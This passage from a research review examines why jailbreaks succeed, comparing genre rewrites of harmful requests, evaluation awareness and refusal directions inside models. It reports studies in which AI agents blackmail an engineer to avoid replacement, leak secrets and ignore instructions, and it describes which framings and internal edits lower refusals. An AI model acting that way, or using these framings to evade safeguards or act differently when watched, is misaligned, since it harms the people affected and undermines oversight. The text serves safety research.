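Bisconti and colleagues' study of folk-tale analysis (January 2026) has the same problem in a stronger form, with an average success rate of 71.3%. Of the 26 models, 20 gave unsafe answers more than half the time. The success rate was 47.5% for Anthropic's models and 91% for both Qwen's and Meta's. Larger models had generally done worse than smaller ones with the hand-written poems, but not here. When a model refused, it rarely identified the harmful content, so Bisconti and colleagues suspect that it refused because the prompt was odd, without having understood the request.

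The prompts combined a story, a scholarly method and a task, and the harmful material was already in the story. A model could therefore produce an "unsafe" answer by restating what the user had supplied. The published rates combine these answers with ones in which the model added harmful details, although only the latter give the user anything new. The scholarly benchmark has less of this problem because its rewrites started from requests, so the details in an answer had to come mostly from the model.

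Chu, Qu and colleagues isolated the effect of the task much better in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026). They gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages, each in an ordinary message that set one of nine harmless tasks. The genre of the request stayed the same throughout. The second column of figures shows how closely the harmful responses followed the supplied passage, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

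| Task | Harmful responses | Closeness to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Translate it | 51.2% | 4.9 |
| Summarise it | 40.0% | 5.0 |
| Explain it | 35.2% | 4.9 |
| Write a story from it | 32.5% | 4.8 |
| Polish it | 31.9% | 4.9 |
| Extend it | 26.8% | 4.8 |
| Help to spread it | 14.5% | 4.6 |
| Write something in its style | 9.5% | 3.0 |
| Write something on its topic | 7.1% | 3.2 |

With the passage and genre held fixed, changing the task from writing on the same topic to translating the passage raised the rate of harmful output from 7% to 51%. These rates do not directly measure how willing models were to do each task, because a faithful translation of a harmful passage will be harmful too, while a new piece on the same topic may not be. Chu and colleagues also relied on an automatic moderation model that agreed with human labels only about 80% of the time. Still, it is clear enough that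 models produced harmful text most often when the task let them repeat someone else's.

Whether that counts as a safety failure is disputed. Chu and colleagues compare the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to turn down material that could harm the public. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, instead tells models to translate, summarise or classify most material that a user supplies, even material they should not write themselves. OpenAI argues that the user already has the text and that many other tools could transform it. However, the model may not add dangerous details or fill in missing ones, even for research.

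These are the rules as of October 2025. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

Chu and colleagues conclude that newer models are not necessarily safer, because GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses 35.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. The 2025 rules cast doubt on this conclusion, since some of the increase may come from GPT-5.2 behaving as OpenAI intends.

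The rules also make the conflicting-goals explanation more concrete. If a developer trains a model to analyse harmful text on request but not to supply any, the model has to detect when its analysis starts to supply harmful text. This is easy to miss when analysing a folk tale, because a fuller account of the story is also a better answer to the task. Training on harmful requests in more genres would not solve this unless the new examples also taught the model where to stop.

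In a smaller test on hateful passages, Chu and colleagues found that telling models to check the material before translating it substantially reduced harmful responses. A safety reminder had a similar effect with the fan-fiction requests. The genre and task stayed the same in each case, so neither made harmful output inevitable.

### Claiming a good purpose

In some cases, a model's answer is supposed to depend on the user's stated purpose. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for. OpenAI admits that a thief could use the second answer, but treats this as misuse by the person rather than misbehaviour by the model. The rules also let a model quote extremist propaganda in a critical or educational discussion. On such subjects, a model that refuses a plain request and answers an academic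 one may be behaving as intended. However, the rules don't allow detailed instructions for making weapons or illegal drugs, even in answer to historical or informational questions.

The benchmarks mix these cases. AILuminate includes hate and sexual content as well as weapons, so developers may want some of the difference in results between plain and scholarly requests. Developer intent could hardly explain the high rates for violent crime (60%) or weapons.

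Claiming a purpose seems to have a fairly weak effect by itself. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested several existing jailbreaks on 11 models, using 100 harmful requests. Attempts succeeded 16% of the time when the request was supposedly for training materials and 54% of the time when it was supposedly for a novel.

Xu and colleagues also had a second copy of each model screen the requests for harmful intent. It let through 53% of those with a training purpose and 50% of those for a novel, so the two purposes looked about equally innocent. Yet the models answered the novel requests more than three times as often as the training ones. That counts against the idea that fiction works only by making a request look legitimate, although a novel also sets a creative task, which may explain the difference. GPT-5 showed almost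 no gap, giving unsafe answers to 24% of the training requests and 26% of those for a novel.

Harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past succeeded 57% of the time, and 75% of them passed the screening. One screening model took the historical wording as a sign of academic or educational interest, though the user had not claimed any. A model can evidently infer a legitimate purpose from how a question is worded. This makes the effects of genre and legitimacy hard to separate, since a request written as a journal article may suggest that the user is a researcher even if the user never mentions research.

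Appeals to scholarly authority can work even when the harmful aim is explicit. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language* (Ge, Kirtane and colleagues, 2025) tested this with stereotyping. Models from 2024 were asked to continue a neutral conversation with an openly biased reply, and GPT-4 rated the bias of each reply from 0 to 4. GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 0 when simply asked. After reading a summary of research on the supposed benefits of stereotypes, seven models averaged between 1.1 and 3.3.

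Invented papers worked about as well as real ones. For the six models that Ge and colleagues tested with both, the average score was 1.95 with real papers and 1.93 with invented ones. Adding author names and journal or conference names made some models more compliant. Apparent authority seems to explain these results better than the quality of the evidence does.

The unnoticed-harm explanation fits these results poorly, because the prompts explicitly asked for harmful bias. The genre explanation does not fit much better, because the models read a scholarly summary but then received a direct instruction and wrote ordinary dialogue. The prompts also cast the model as someone persuaded by the research, so persona may have contributed, although a standard role-play attack scored 0 on all three models where Ge and colleagues tried it. Their method failed on Claude and OpenAI's o1 because those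 models did not summarise the papers, so it is unclear whether the method would have worked if they had.

### Questions from a learner

In *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the fan-fiction study) rewrote 50 harmful commands as questions a curious student might ask and put them to 22 models. On average, each question succeeded against 16.5 of the models, or 75%. OpenAI's o3 was the most resistant, with the attack succeeding less than 20% of the time.

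The questions averaged only 25 words, so length can hardly explain their effect, though it might explain some of the effect of poems and stories. Other differences may matter, since the questions were softer than the commands, asked for detailed explanations and often presented the matter as hypothetical. Luo, Wang and colleagues checked that each question kept the original aim, but a more general answer can satisfy a question about how something works than would satisfy a command to produce instructions.

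Their main measure of success was also generous, because it counted any answer without a recognisable refusal phrase, even a vague lecture on the dangers of a subject. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 rate the successful answers from the 12 most vulnerable models for practical detail, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.38, so many of the answers contained something usable.

This study's result is hard to explain by genre shift because learners' questions are among the most ordinary things people type into a chatbot. The request stayed in the chat genre, where refusal should be strongest, and most models still answered. A defender of the coverage version could say that safety training contains many harmful commands and few harmful questions. That may be right, but "genre" would then mean little more than phrasing.

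### Risk words and document form

Changing the genre of a request usually changes its vocabulary too. To see which matters more, Chen and colleagues varied the two separately in requests for malicious code. Five small models refused 37.5% to 66% of ordinary requests with the risk words removed, but only 0% to 9% of requests that kept those words and were written as engineering specifications. The averages for the five models, with 104 requests in each condition, were as follows:

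| Share of requests refused | Risk words kept | Risk words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 94% | 50% |
| Engineering specification | 2% | 1% |

Removing the risk words from an ordinary request lowered the refusal rate by 44 percentage points, so vocabulary does affect refusal. But putting the request in specification form while keeping the risk words lowered it by 92 points.

It is too early to attribute this to genre, however, because the specifications also gave the model a role, were longer, contained more implementation details and set different output requirements. Chen and colleagues say the separate effects of these changes still need to be identified.

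One of their control experiments suggests that the requested output affects a model's internal state more than the layout does. On harmless programming tasks, they measured how strongly that state pointed towards producing code rather than explaining or reviewing it. Changing the requested output raised this reading by 0.17 to 0.49, depending on the model, while changing the layout from prose to the separate fields of a technical document changed it by at most 0.025. The specifications for malicious code had raised the same reading in all five models.

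The task had a large effect on this measurement, while layout, the most visible mark of the genre, had almost none. That favours the conflicting-goals explanation, or a version of the genre-shift hypothesis in which a specification matters because of what it normally requires. The control measured an internal state, not refusal, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that this state causes the fall in refusals.

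A model that stops refusing does not necessarily give useful help. When Mistral, one of the five, received specifications without risk words, it refused none, but 53 of its 104 responses were garbled. In a separate test on eight models, Chen and colleagues ran the code that an optimised version of the attack had produced, and the code did what the malicious request asked for in 29% of cases.

### Explaining the results without genre

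The experiments differ a good deal in what they leave for genre to explain.

| Experiment | Did the genre change? | Could the task explain the result? | Could a claimed or implied purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly rewrites | Yes | Yes; every rewrite set one | Partly, since scholarly forms suggest study |
| Folk-tale analysis | Yes | Yes; the model had to analyse material supplied in the tale | Partly, for the same reason |
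| Harmful passages in ordinary tasks | No | Yes, by design | No; the user claimed none |
| Scientific language | Only in the supporting material | Probably not | Yes, perhaps with help from the assigned role |
| Learners' questions | No | Partly, through the request for an explanation | Yes, together with softer wording |
| Engineering specifications | Yes | Yes, through the demands on the output | Partly, through the assigned role |

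Taken alone, each of these results can be explained without genre. In three of the six experiments the request itself did not change genre, and in the other three the researchers added a task that could have produced the same effect. The variation among the five scholarly rewrites is slightly better evidence for genre, because all of them set a task and their success rates still ranged from 37% to 65%. But the tasks also differed, and some may have been better at drawing out an answer.

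Comparing the specifications with verse strengthens the case for genre. Unnoticed harm could explain why poems work, since many of them drop the alarming words, but the specifications work with those words in place. A competing task could explain the specifications, but not the machine-written poems, which set no separate task. Genre shifting would explain both with a single cause, while rejecting it leaves at least two causes to find. This advantage is modest, because two causes may really be at work. It could also disappear if models refused ordinary chat messages with the same role, length and output demands about as rarely as they refused the specifications, since genre would then not be needed to explain why the specifications work.

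## When the model takes the text for a test or a story

A prompt can also affect a model's behaviour by suggesting why the text exists. A model may treat a harmful request as an item in a safety test, which matters because most evidence on jailbreaks comes from tests. It may also treat a folder of office emails as the opening of a thriller, so the genre-shift hypothesis might also explain failures in which nobody asked for anything harmful.

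### Two predictions about tests

Exam questions are meant to be answered, and the answers affect only a mark. The compliance-norm version of the hypothesis therefore predicts that models will answer harmful requests more often when the requests look like exam questions, grading tasks or benchmark items.

The opposite prediction is that models are more careful when they take a text for a test. A blunt harmful request with no context is typical of a safety test, and developers train models to refuse very similar requests. A safety test would then be a genre where refusal is normal. Safety tests can't separate the two versions of the hypothesis, even though such a genre seemed a good way to do so. They look so much like safety training data that the coverage version also predicts refusal.

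Some researchers change the framing by stating in the prompt that the request is part of a test. Others measure or alter test awareness, a model's recognition that someone is probably evaluating it. This recognition may appear in the model's stated reasoning, or only in its internal states, where a probe may detect it.

### Telling the model about the test

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models harmful requests from HarmBench under several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, consistent with the second prediction. But adding instead that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%. Test awareness can hardly explain both results. Perhaps either statement suggests that the answer matters to someone.

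An academic framing left the average almost unchanged, at 18.1%. The large effects of Icaro Lab's scholarly rewrites were therefore probably due to more than the academic setting.

The models varied widely around these averages. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, a small older model, but only 21 of the 140 comparisons between a framing and the original request were statistically significant. Scoring the responses by searching for stock phrases, instead of using a judge model, reduced the number of significant effects from 21 to one.

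Refusals can also fall without a matching rise in harmful answers. Nayan and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of tasks, each with a realistic and a hypothetical version. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% on the realistic versions to 10.7% on the hypothetical ones, but clear compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%. Nearly all of the difference was a rise in ambiguous answers.

### Altering test awareness

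In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tried to directly change whether models take a prompt for a test. They collected passages in which three open models reasoned that the user might be testing them, and trained a probe to distinguish the internal states behind those passages from the states behind ordinary reasoning. They then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken the pattern the probe had found.

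One experiment measured the effect on behaviour using 150 pairs of harmful tasks for a document tool, such as forging an academic transcript. One task in each pair named a real university and the other an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows the share of tasks each model carried out.

| Model | University | Unedited | Less test-aware | More test-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
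| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Before any editing, all three models carried out the tasks nearly twice as often when the university was invented. This fits the first prediction, but it could also mean that the models judged the harm correctly, since a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist is less harmful.

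The edits affected the models differently. Increasing test awareness made QwQ and Distill-Qwen comply more, as if nothing were at stake, and reducing it made them comply less. In Qwen3, reducing test awareness doubled compliance, which fits the second prediction. But increasing it did not make Qwen3 more careful, so the edit may have disturbed refusal in some other way.

Two further results make the experiment harder to interpret. The edits changed both how often the models mentioned being tested and how often they described a scenario as hypothetical, and these two thoughts could have different effects. When Abdelnabi and Salem used ordinary harmful requests instead of tool tasks, they saw no significant change in compliance, though they suspect their judge model missed partial refusals.

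In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) later looked for neurons, the individual units of the network, whose activity changed most when QwQ wrote that it was in a test. Holding 5,000 of them at their usual level of activity nearly eliminated such statements. It also made QwQ refuse less, whereas Abdelnabi and Salem had found that the same model complied less when they made it less test-aware.

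To investigate why refusal fell, Feng and colleagues then looked at SORRY-Bench questions on which QwQ had not mentioned a test either with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 of the neurons steady lowered refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while doing the same to random neurons lowered them only to 54.5%. Since QwQ had not written that it suspected a test even without the intervention, the loss of a written suspicion can't explain the drop.

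Across SORRY-Bench, they estimate that removing the written suspicion accounts for only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, and that share may be zero. About half comes from removing the neurons' own contribution to the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal states that affects whether it refuses. Unstated test awareness could explain at most the remaining 39–47%, which also includes the effect of any other internal changes. An experiment that seems to show a model refusing because it suspects a test may therefore have partly switched off refusal itself.

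Anthropic has run similar experiments for its system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including some for fake or fictional content. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, which discusses the results, notes that suppressing a feature for "fake or suspicious content" made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

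Anthropic suppressed a direction in Claude Opus 4.6 that distinguishes testing from conversation. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to a rate above Opus 4.5's and Haiku 4.5's but below Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing random directions had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the rise. An overlap between test awareness and safe behaviour, like the one in QwQ, is harder to rule out. Both experiments also covered misbehaviour in general, so they are only indirect evidence about harmful requests.

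### Which test the model suspects

Each of the two predictions may be right about a different kind of test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3-32B's reasoning sometimes suggests that the user is testing its abilities, such as following instructions, and sometimes its safety. They chose 55 harmful prompts that often led the model to mention tests and collected 500 responses to each. Comparing responses to the same prompts, they found that the model complied 57% of the time when its reasoning suggested a test of ability and 25% when it suggested a test of safety.

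To find out whether the suspicion affected compliance, the researchers took responses that had not mentioned a test, inserted a sentence about one into the model's reasoning, and let the model continue. Compared with the plain statement that the user was testing the model, ten of the 11 sentences they tried shifted compliance in the expected direction, up for tests of ability and down for tests of safety. In the comparison they emphasise, compliance rates differed by 22 points between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. OLMo 3, a model from another developer, showed a similar pattern.

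This is fairly good evidence that a model's behaviour depends on what kind of test it takes the prompt to be, but weaker evidence that an exam makes harmful content normal. Qwen3 refused 43% of the time when it suspected a test of ability and 35% of the time when it mentioned no test. The prompts differed between the two groups, so the suspicion may not have caused the higher refusal rate. But the results don't suggest that it made the model more compliant than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

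Test awareness could also distort comparisons between genres. Plain harmful requests are easy to recognise as safety tests, while poems and stories may be harder. If so, attack success rises partly because the model no longer recognises the request as a test. In Zhuang and Aranguri's data, the overall refusal rate was about 10 points higher than the rate for responses that didn't mention testing. Even if test awareness caused that whole difference, it would explain less than a third of the 35-point rise for machine-written poems. The effect is probably smaller on most test sets, since these prompts were unusually likely to trigger test awareness. A genre experiment could test this explanation by measuring test awareness for both the plain and the rewritten version of each request.

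Counting the responses that mention a test would not show how often a model recognizes one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 60%. A draft study of 32,000 responses, *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, likewise found that the framing of a prompt predicted changes in refusal better than anything the models wrote about being tested.

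### Is a test a genre?

Recognising a test looks a lot like recognising a genre. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that probes could distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages in all six open models they examined. The distinction was already present in versions of OLMo 3 that had only been pretrained, and it became clearer with assistant training. Yet at least 94% of each model's responses to one benchmark contained no sign of test awareness.

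Much apparent test awareness may be sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues first asked models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The best model scored 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then used a set of prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark items and some test questions looked casual. The best score fell to 0.62, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.64 to 0.49. Llama had apparently been recognising the format of benchmarks, with little ability to tell whether a prompt was really part of a test.

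This fits the first premise of the genre-shift hypothesis better than it fits a theory in which the model works out the evaluator's intentions. It also means that two prompts with the same purpose can arouse different amounts of suspicion. However, the experiments that recorded harmful compliance mostly changed a sentence, a name or an internal state. None compared a plain harmful request with the same request in a real exam format, so the effect of the exam genre is still unknown.

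### Blackmail in a staged office

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which no user asked for anything harmful. It tested 16 models as agents, meaning they could act on their own with tools such as email. Anthropic gave each agent a harmless business goal at a fictional company, then gave it information showing that the company planned to replace it or had changed direction in a way that conflicted with its goal.

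The best-known scenario had appeared earlier in the Claude 4 system card, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. In other scenarios, models leaked confidential information to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that in the most extreme scenario, most of the models took actions that led to an executive's death.

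According to Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer behaved this way in at least some cases, when it was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals. They often did so despite direct instructions not to. Anthropic called this behavior agentic misalignment.

Some people explain these results by genre, because the scenarios resemble a familiar kind of text. The results are not jailbreaks, since nobody was trying to get past the models' safety training.

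### The case for the thriller

In the scenario, an AI is about to be shut down and happens to learn a secret about the man responsible. These facts would rarely occur together in ordinary office correspondence, but they could form the plot of a thriller. A secret introduced early in a story usually matters later, and a threatened AI in science fiction usually resists. According to the genre-shifting explanation, a model that continues the text in the most likely way will therefore use the secret.

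Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic defend a version of this view in *Teaching Claude Why*. They propose that Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI would behave in such a story. They argue that this happens because almost all of Claude's safety training took place in chats without tools.

Their account combines the two versions of the genre-shift hypothesis. A lack of coverage explains why safety training fails to control the model's behaviour, and the norms of the genre explain what the model does instead. The account needs both parts because a gap in training alone doesn't explain why the model would choose blackmail over a polite complaint.

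A test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research offers some support for this account. The model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. The researchers suggest that the other names detached the model from the character that safety training had shaped. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude. A new name changes the character but not the genre, so persona selection explains the difference at least as well.

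Training on different stories provides stronger evidence. Kutasov and colleagues generated clearly fictional stories in which an AI follows the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The stories did not concern blackmail or copy the test scenarios. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats, and trained a comparison model on only the chats. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less as an agent. Training on a larger collection that also included other documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

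This resembles the test of the compliance-norm version in which researchers would rewrite pretraining stories. The model's behaviour did change, so its expectations about AI characters probably contributed to the blackmail. But stories about an admirable AI also teach good values, so they may have worked as safety training in an unusual format. Chats in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas were not fiction, yet they reduced the misbehaviour to almost nothing. A better comparison would use equally moral stories with human heroes. If the model's picture of fictional AIs is the problem, these stories should help much less than the ones about AIs.

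### Replies to the thriller argument

When Anthropic told Claude to decide whether it was in a test before acting, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the view that the blackmail was a harmless performance by a model that had recognized the scenario as a test.

This is less of a problem for the thriller argument itself, because reading a text as a story is different from reading it as a test. A character in a thriller believes that the events are real, so a model continuing the story should write as if they were. A model that mentions a test has stepped outside the story. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning "metagaming", by analogy with a player who uses knowledge from outside a tabletop game to choose a move within it. On the thriller argument, a model's statement that the situation is real could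 be part of the story. The statement might also result from the choice to blackmail, if a model already inclined towards blackmail is more likely to write that the threat is genuine.

This defence lets the argument fit almost anything the model says. If the model calls the scenario real, it is in character, and if it calls the scenario staged, it has left the story. A defender would need a way to tell whether the model treats the text as fiction without relying on what the model does next. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests one, because the researchers suppressed features that included some for fictional content. If the model misbehaves because it recognises fiction, suppressing those features should make it behave better. In the published example, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content made the model behave worse, but that feature may respond to signs of a test rather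 than to storytelling.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models on agentic misalignment scenarios and found that most almost never mentioned being tested. Where test awareness did occur, it depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Adding convincing names and dates to a scenario's emails may therefore do little to change how a model interprets them.

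A second objection is that the scenarios also gave the models a reason to misbehave. An agent whose goal is threatened might choose blackmail because it is the one effective way to remove the threat. This is a form of the conflicting-goals explanation, and it doesn't depend on how the model classifies the text's genre.

Removing part of a scenario does not easily separate the two explanations. *Why Did My Model Do That?* studied a different scenario, in which Kimi K2.5 reported its company's surveillance activities to outsiders 65% of the time. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero, but this change removed both the plot and the wrongdoing that the model was reporting. DeepSeek v3.2 never reported anything in the original scenario, so a dramatic set-up does not lead every model to act this way.

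Another reply is that even if the thriller argument is true, an AI that was only playing an evil AI can do the same damage (The Next Web, 2026). If an agent with a working email account sends a threat, the threat is real whether or not the agent was continuing a story. But the argument does affect what the results predict. If the behaviour depends on dramatic cues, it should be rare in dull workplaces and more common in real crises, which can look a lot like fiction.

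### What happened to the behaviour

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment evaluation, according to The Next Web. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so partly because Anthropic trained them on scenarios with a similar structure. Kutasov and colleagues say that no other production models received this training, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. A model can therefore score zero on a well-known test and still have the underlying problem.

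Other organisations have tested for sabotage in a more ordinary setting. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of one sabotaging safety research. This is encouraging, but the thriller argument would also predict it, because a coding task has little drama. The models differed from those in the earlier tests, as did the setting, so the result doesn't favour the thriller argument over better safety training as an explanation.

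### How far the hypothesis extends

The genre-shift hypothesis began as a claim about harmful requests, but the office scenarios contain no such requests. A more general claim still applies: where safety training has little effect, a model tends to do what its pretraining makes likely for that kind of text. The story experiment supports this claim for Claude, and the difference between ability tests and safety tests gives it some support for two other models.

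It is much less certain that the relevant genre is the thriller. The experiments varied the AI's name, the character of fictional AIs and the format of the safety training. The effects of these changes could come from a change of persona or a lack of training with tools, neither of which requires the model to treat the emails as a story.

A more direct test would keep the facts, the tools and the AI's name the same but remove the drama. The notice of replacement could appear in a routine maintenance schedule, and the evidence of the affair in a few hotel receipts among hundreds of expense claims. The researchers would first have to confirm that the model had identified both facts and their implications. If it then resorted to blackmail much less often, the thriller-like presentation would be a good explanation for the behavior. If the rate stayed the same, the model would be responding to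 the opportunity for blackmail rather than the plot.

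## What happens inside the model: harm recognition and refusal

A model that refuses a plain request but answers it when it is rewritten in another genre may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Only the first explanation requires the internal signs of harm to weaken when the model stops refusing.

Researchers can look for these signs in open models, whose internal states anyone can record and edit. Here, a model "recognises" harm if its internal states differ measurably between harmful requests and matched harmless ones. This doesn't imply that the model understands harm as a person would.

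### The refusal direction

As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each token. A direction is a pattern across these numbers, and a token's state can contain more or less of it. The usual way to find one is to subtract one average from another:

direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

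Suppose each state had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. A new request with the state (4, 9) would count as resembling the harmful ones, whatever its second number represents.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). According to Chua and colleagues, the paper used the states from the end of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Removing the direction found there stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This was strong evidence because the researchers changed the internal state and saw the behaviour change.

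Later work questions whether one direction is enough to control refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) cites studies that found several independent refusal directions, and treats the number needed as an open question. The 11 directions studied in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) produced different kinds of refusal when strengthened, such as one that cites the model's limitations.

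*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes a similar split in Gemma-2-9B ("register" means the style of the refusal). Strengthening one set of internal features made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions for safety reasons, including one case where it warned that learning Spanish could be dangerous. Strengthening another set made it refuse 7 of 50 by explaining what a language model cannot do. Strengthening random features by the same amount caused no refusals in 150 attempts. If refusal has several parts, a change of genre could weaken one without affecting the others, and a study that measures a single direction might miss this.

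### A separate signal for harm

When a model is about to refuse a plainly worded harmful request, a direction computed from such requests could reflect either the harmful content or the coming refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) by doing the same subtraction at the last token of the user's request, instead of at the formatting tokens that follow it and introduce the answer. According to Chua and colleagues, this gave a different direction, which tracks whether the model registers the content as harmful rather than whether it is about to refuse.

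Chua and colleagues then measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and close to right angles in the later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. A prompt can therefore raise one signal without raising the other, so a model can register harm and still not refuse.

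However, the "harm" direction may respond to alarming words as well as to harmful aims. Chua and colleagues computed it from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 ordinary chat prompts, and Golchin and Wetter had found AdvBench to be full of phrases that make bad intent explicit. Computing the direction from harmful and harmless requests on the same topic would reduce this problem.

### Role-play with the request in plain sight

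In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li made that comparison by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. To give an invented example, a question about forging someone's signature could be paired with one about making your own signature more legible. They then put both requests into four role-plays that are closer to professional documents than to fiction: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. The harmful requests kept their original wording, so a lack of risk words cannot explain the results, though it might for verse.

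Four open models refused between 41% and 99% of the plain requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. Role-play lowered the refusal rate to between 0% and 10%, averaged over the four role-plays.

To see what changed inside, the researchers first subtracted the average state for plain harmless requests from the average for plain harmful ones. This gave them a plain contrast. They did the same for the role-play versions, and then calculated how much of the plain contrast remained:

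score = (role-play contrast · plain contrast) ÷ (plain contrast · plain contrast)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A score of 1 means the whole contrast remains, and 0 means none of it remains in the original direction. For example, if the plain contrast is (10, 0) and the role-play contrast is (3, 4), the score is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3. The score also equals the length of the role-play contrast relative to the plain one (0.5) times the cosine between them (0.6).

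Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the score separately over the words of the request and over the formatting tokens where the answer begins. They call the proposed link between harm recognition and refusal the "safety relay". The table gives the scores for AdvBench requests, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. "Refusal lost" covers requests that the model refused only in their plain form, and "refusal kept" covers those that it refused in both forms.

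| Model | At the request, refusal lost | Start of answer, refusal lost | Start of answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | – |

(Qwen3-14B never refused a request in a role-play, so it has no figure in the last column.)

Most of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests remained at the request, but little remained by the start of the answer. When the model went on to refuse, the score at the request was about the same, at 0.74 to 0.83. Refusals differed from answers instead in the contrast at the start of the answer. The same pattern appeared with HarmBench requests, in a much larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and when Qwen3 reasoned before answering.

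These results are evidence against the explanation that this kind of jailbreak works because the model fails to notice the harm. They do not favour genre shifting over conflicting goals or a change of role, since all three predict that the model recognises the harm and answers anyway. The last column complicates the finding because role-play greatly weakened the signal in every case. Even when the models still refused, no more than 30% of the contrast remained at the start of the answer.

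Part of the pattern arises because these models process text from left to right, so text after the request cannot change the model's states at the request. The task and answer rules at the end of each role-play could therefore affect only the later position. The persona and scenario came before the request and could have weakened the contrast there, but they did so only slightly.

The plain prompts also differed from the role-plays in having a short standard system message, so two things changed at once. Gemma showed the same pattern even though its format doesn't allow such a message, which suggests that the message was not the main cause.

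### Restoring refusal

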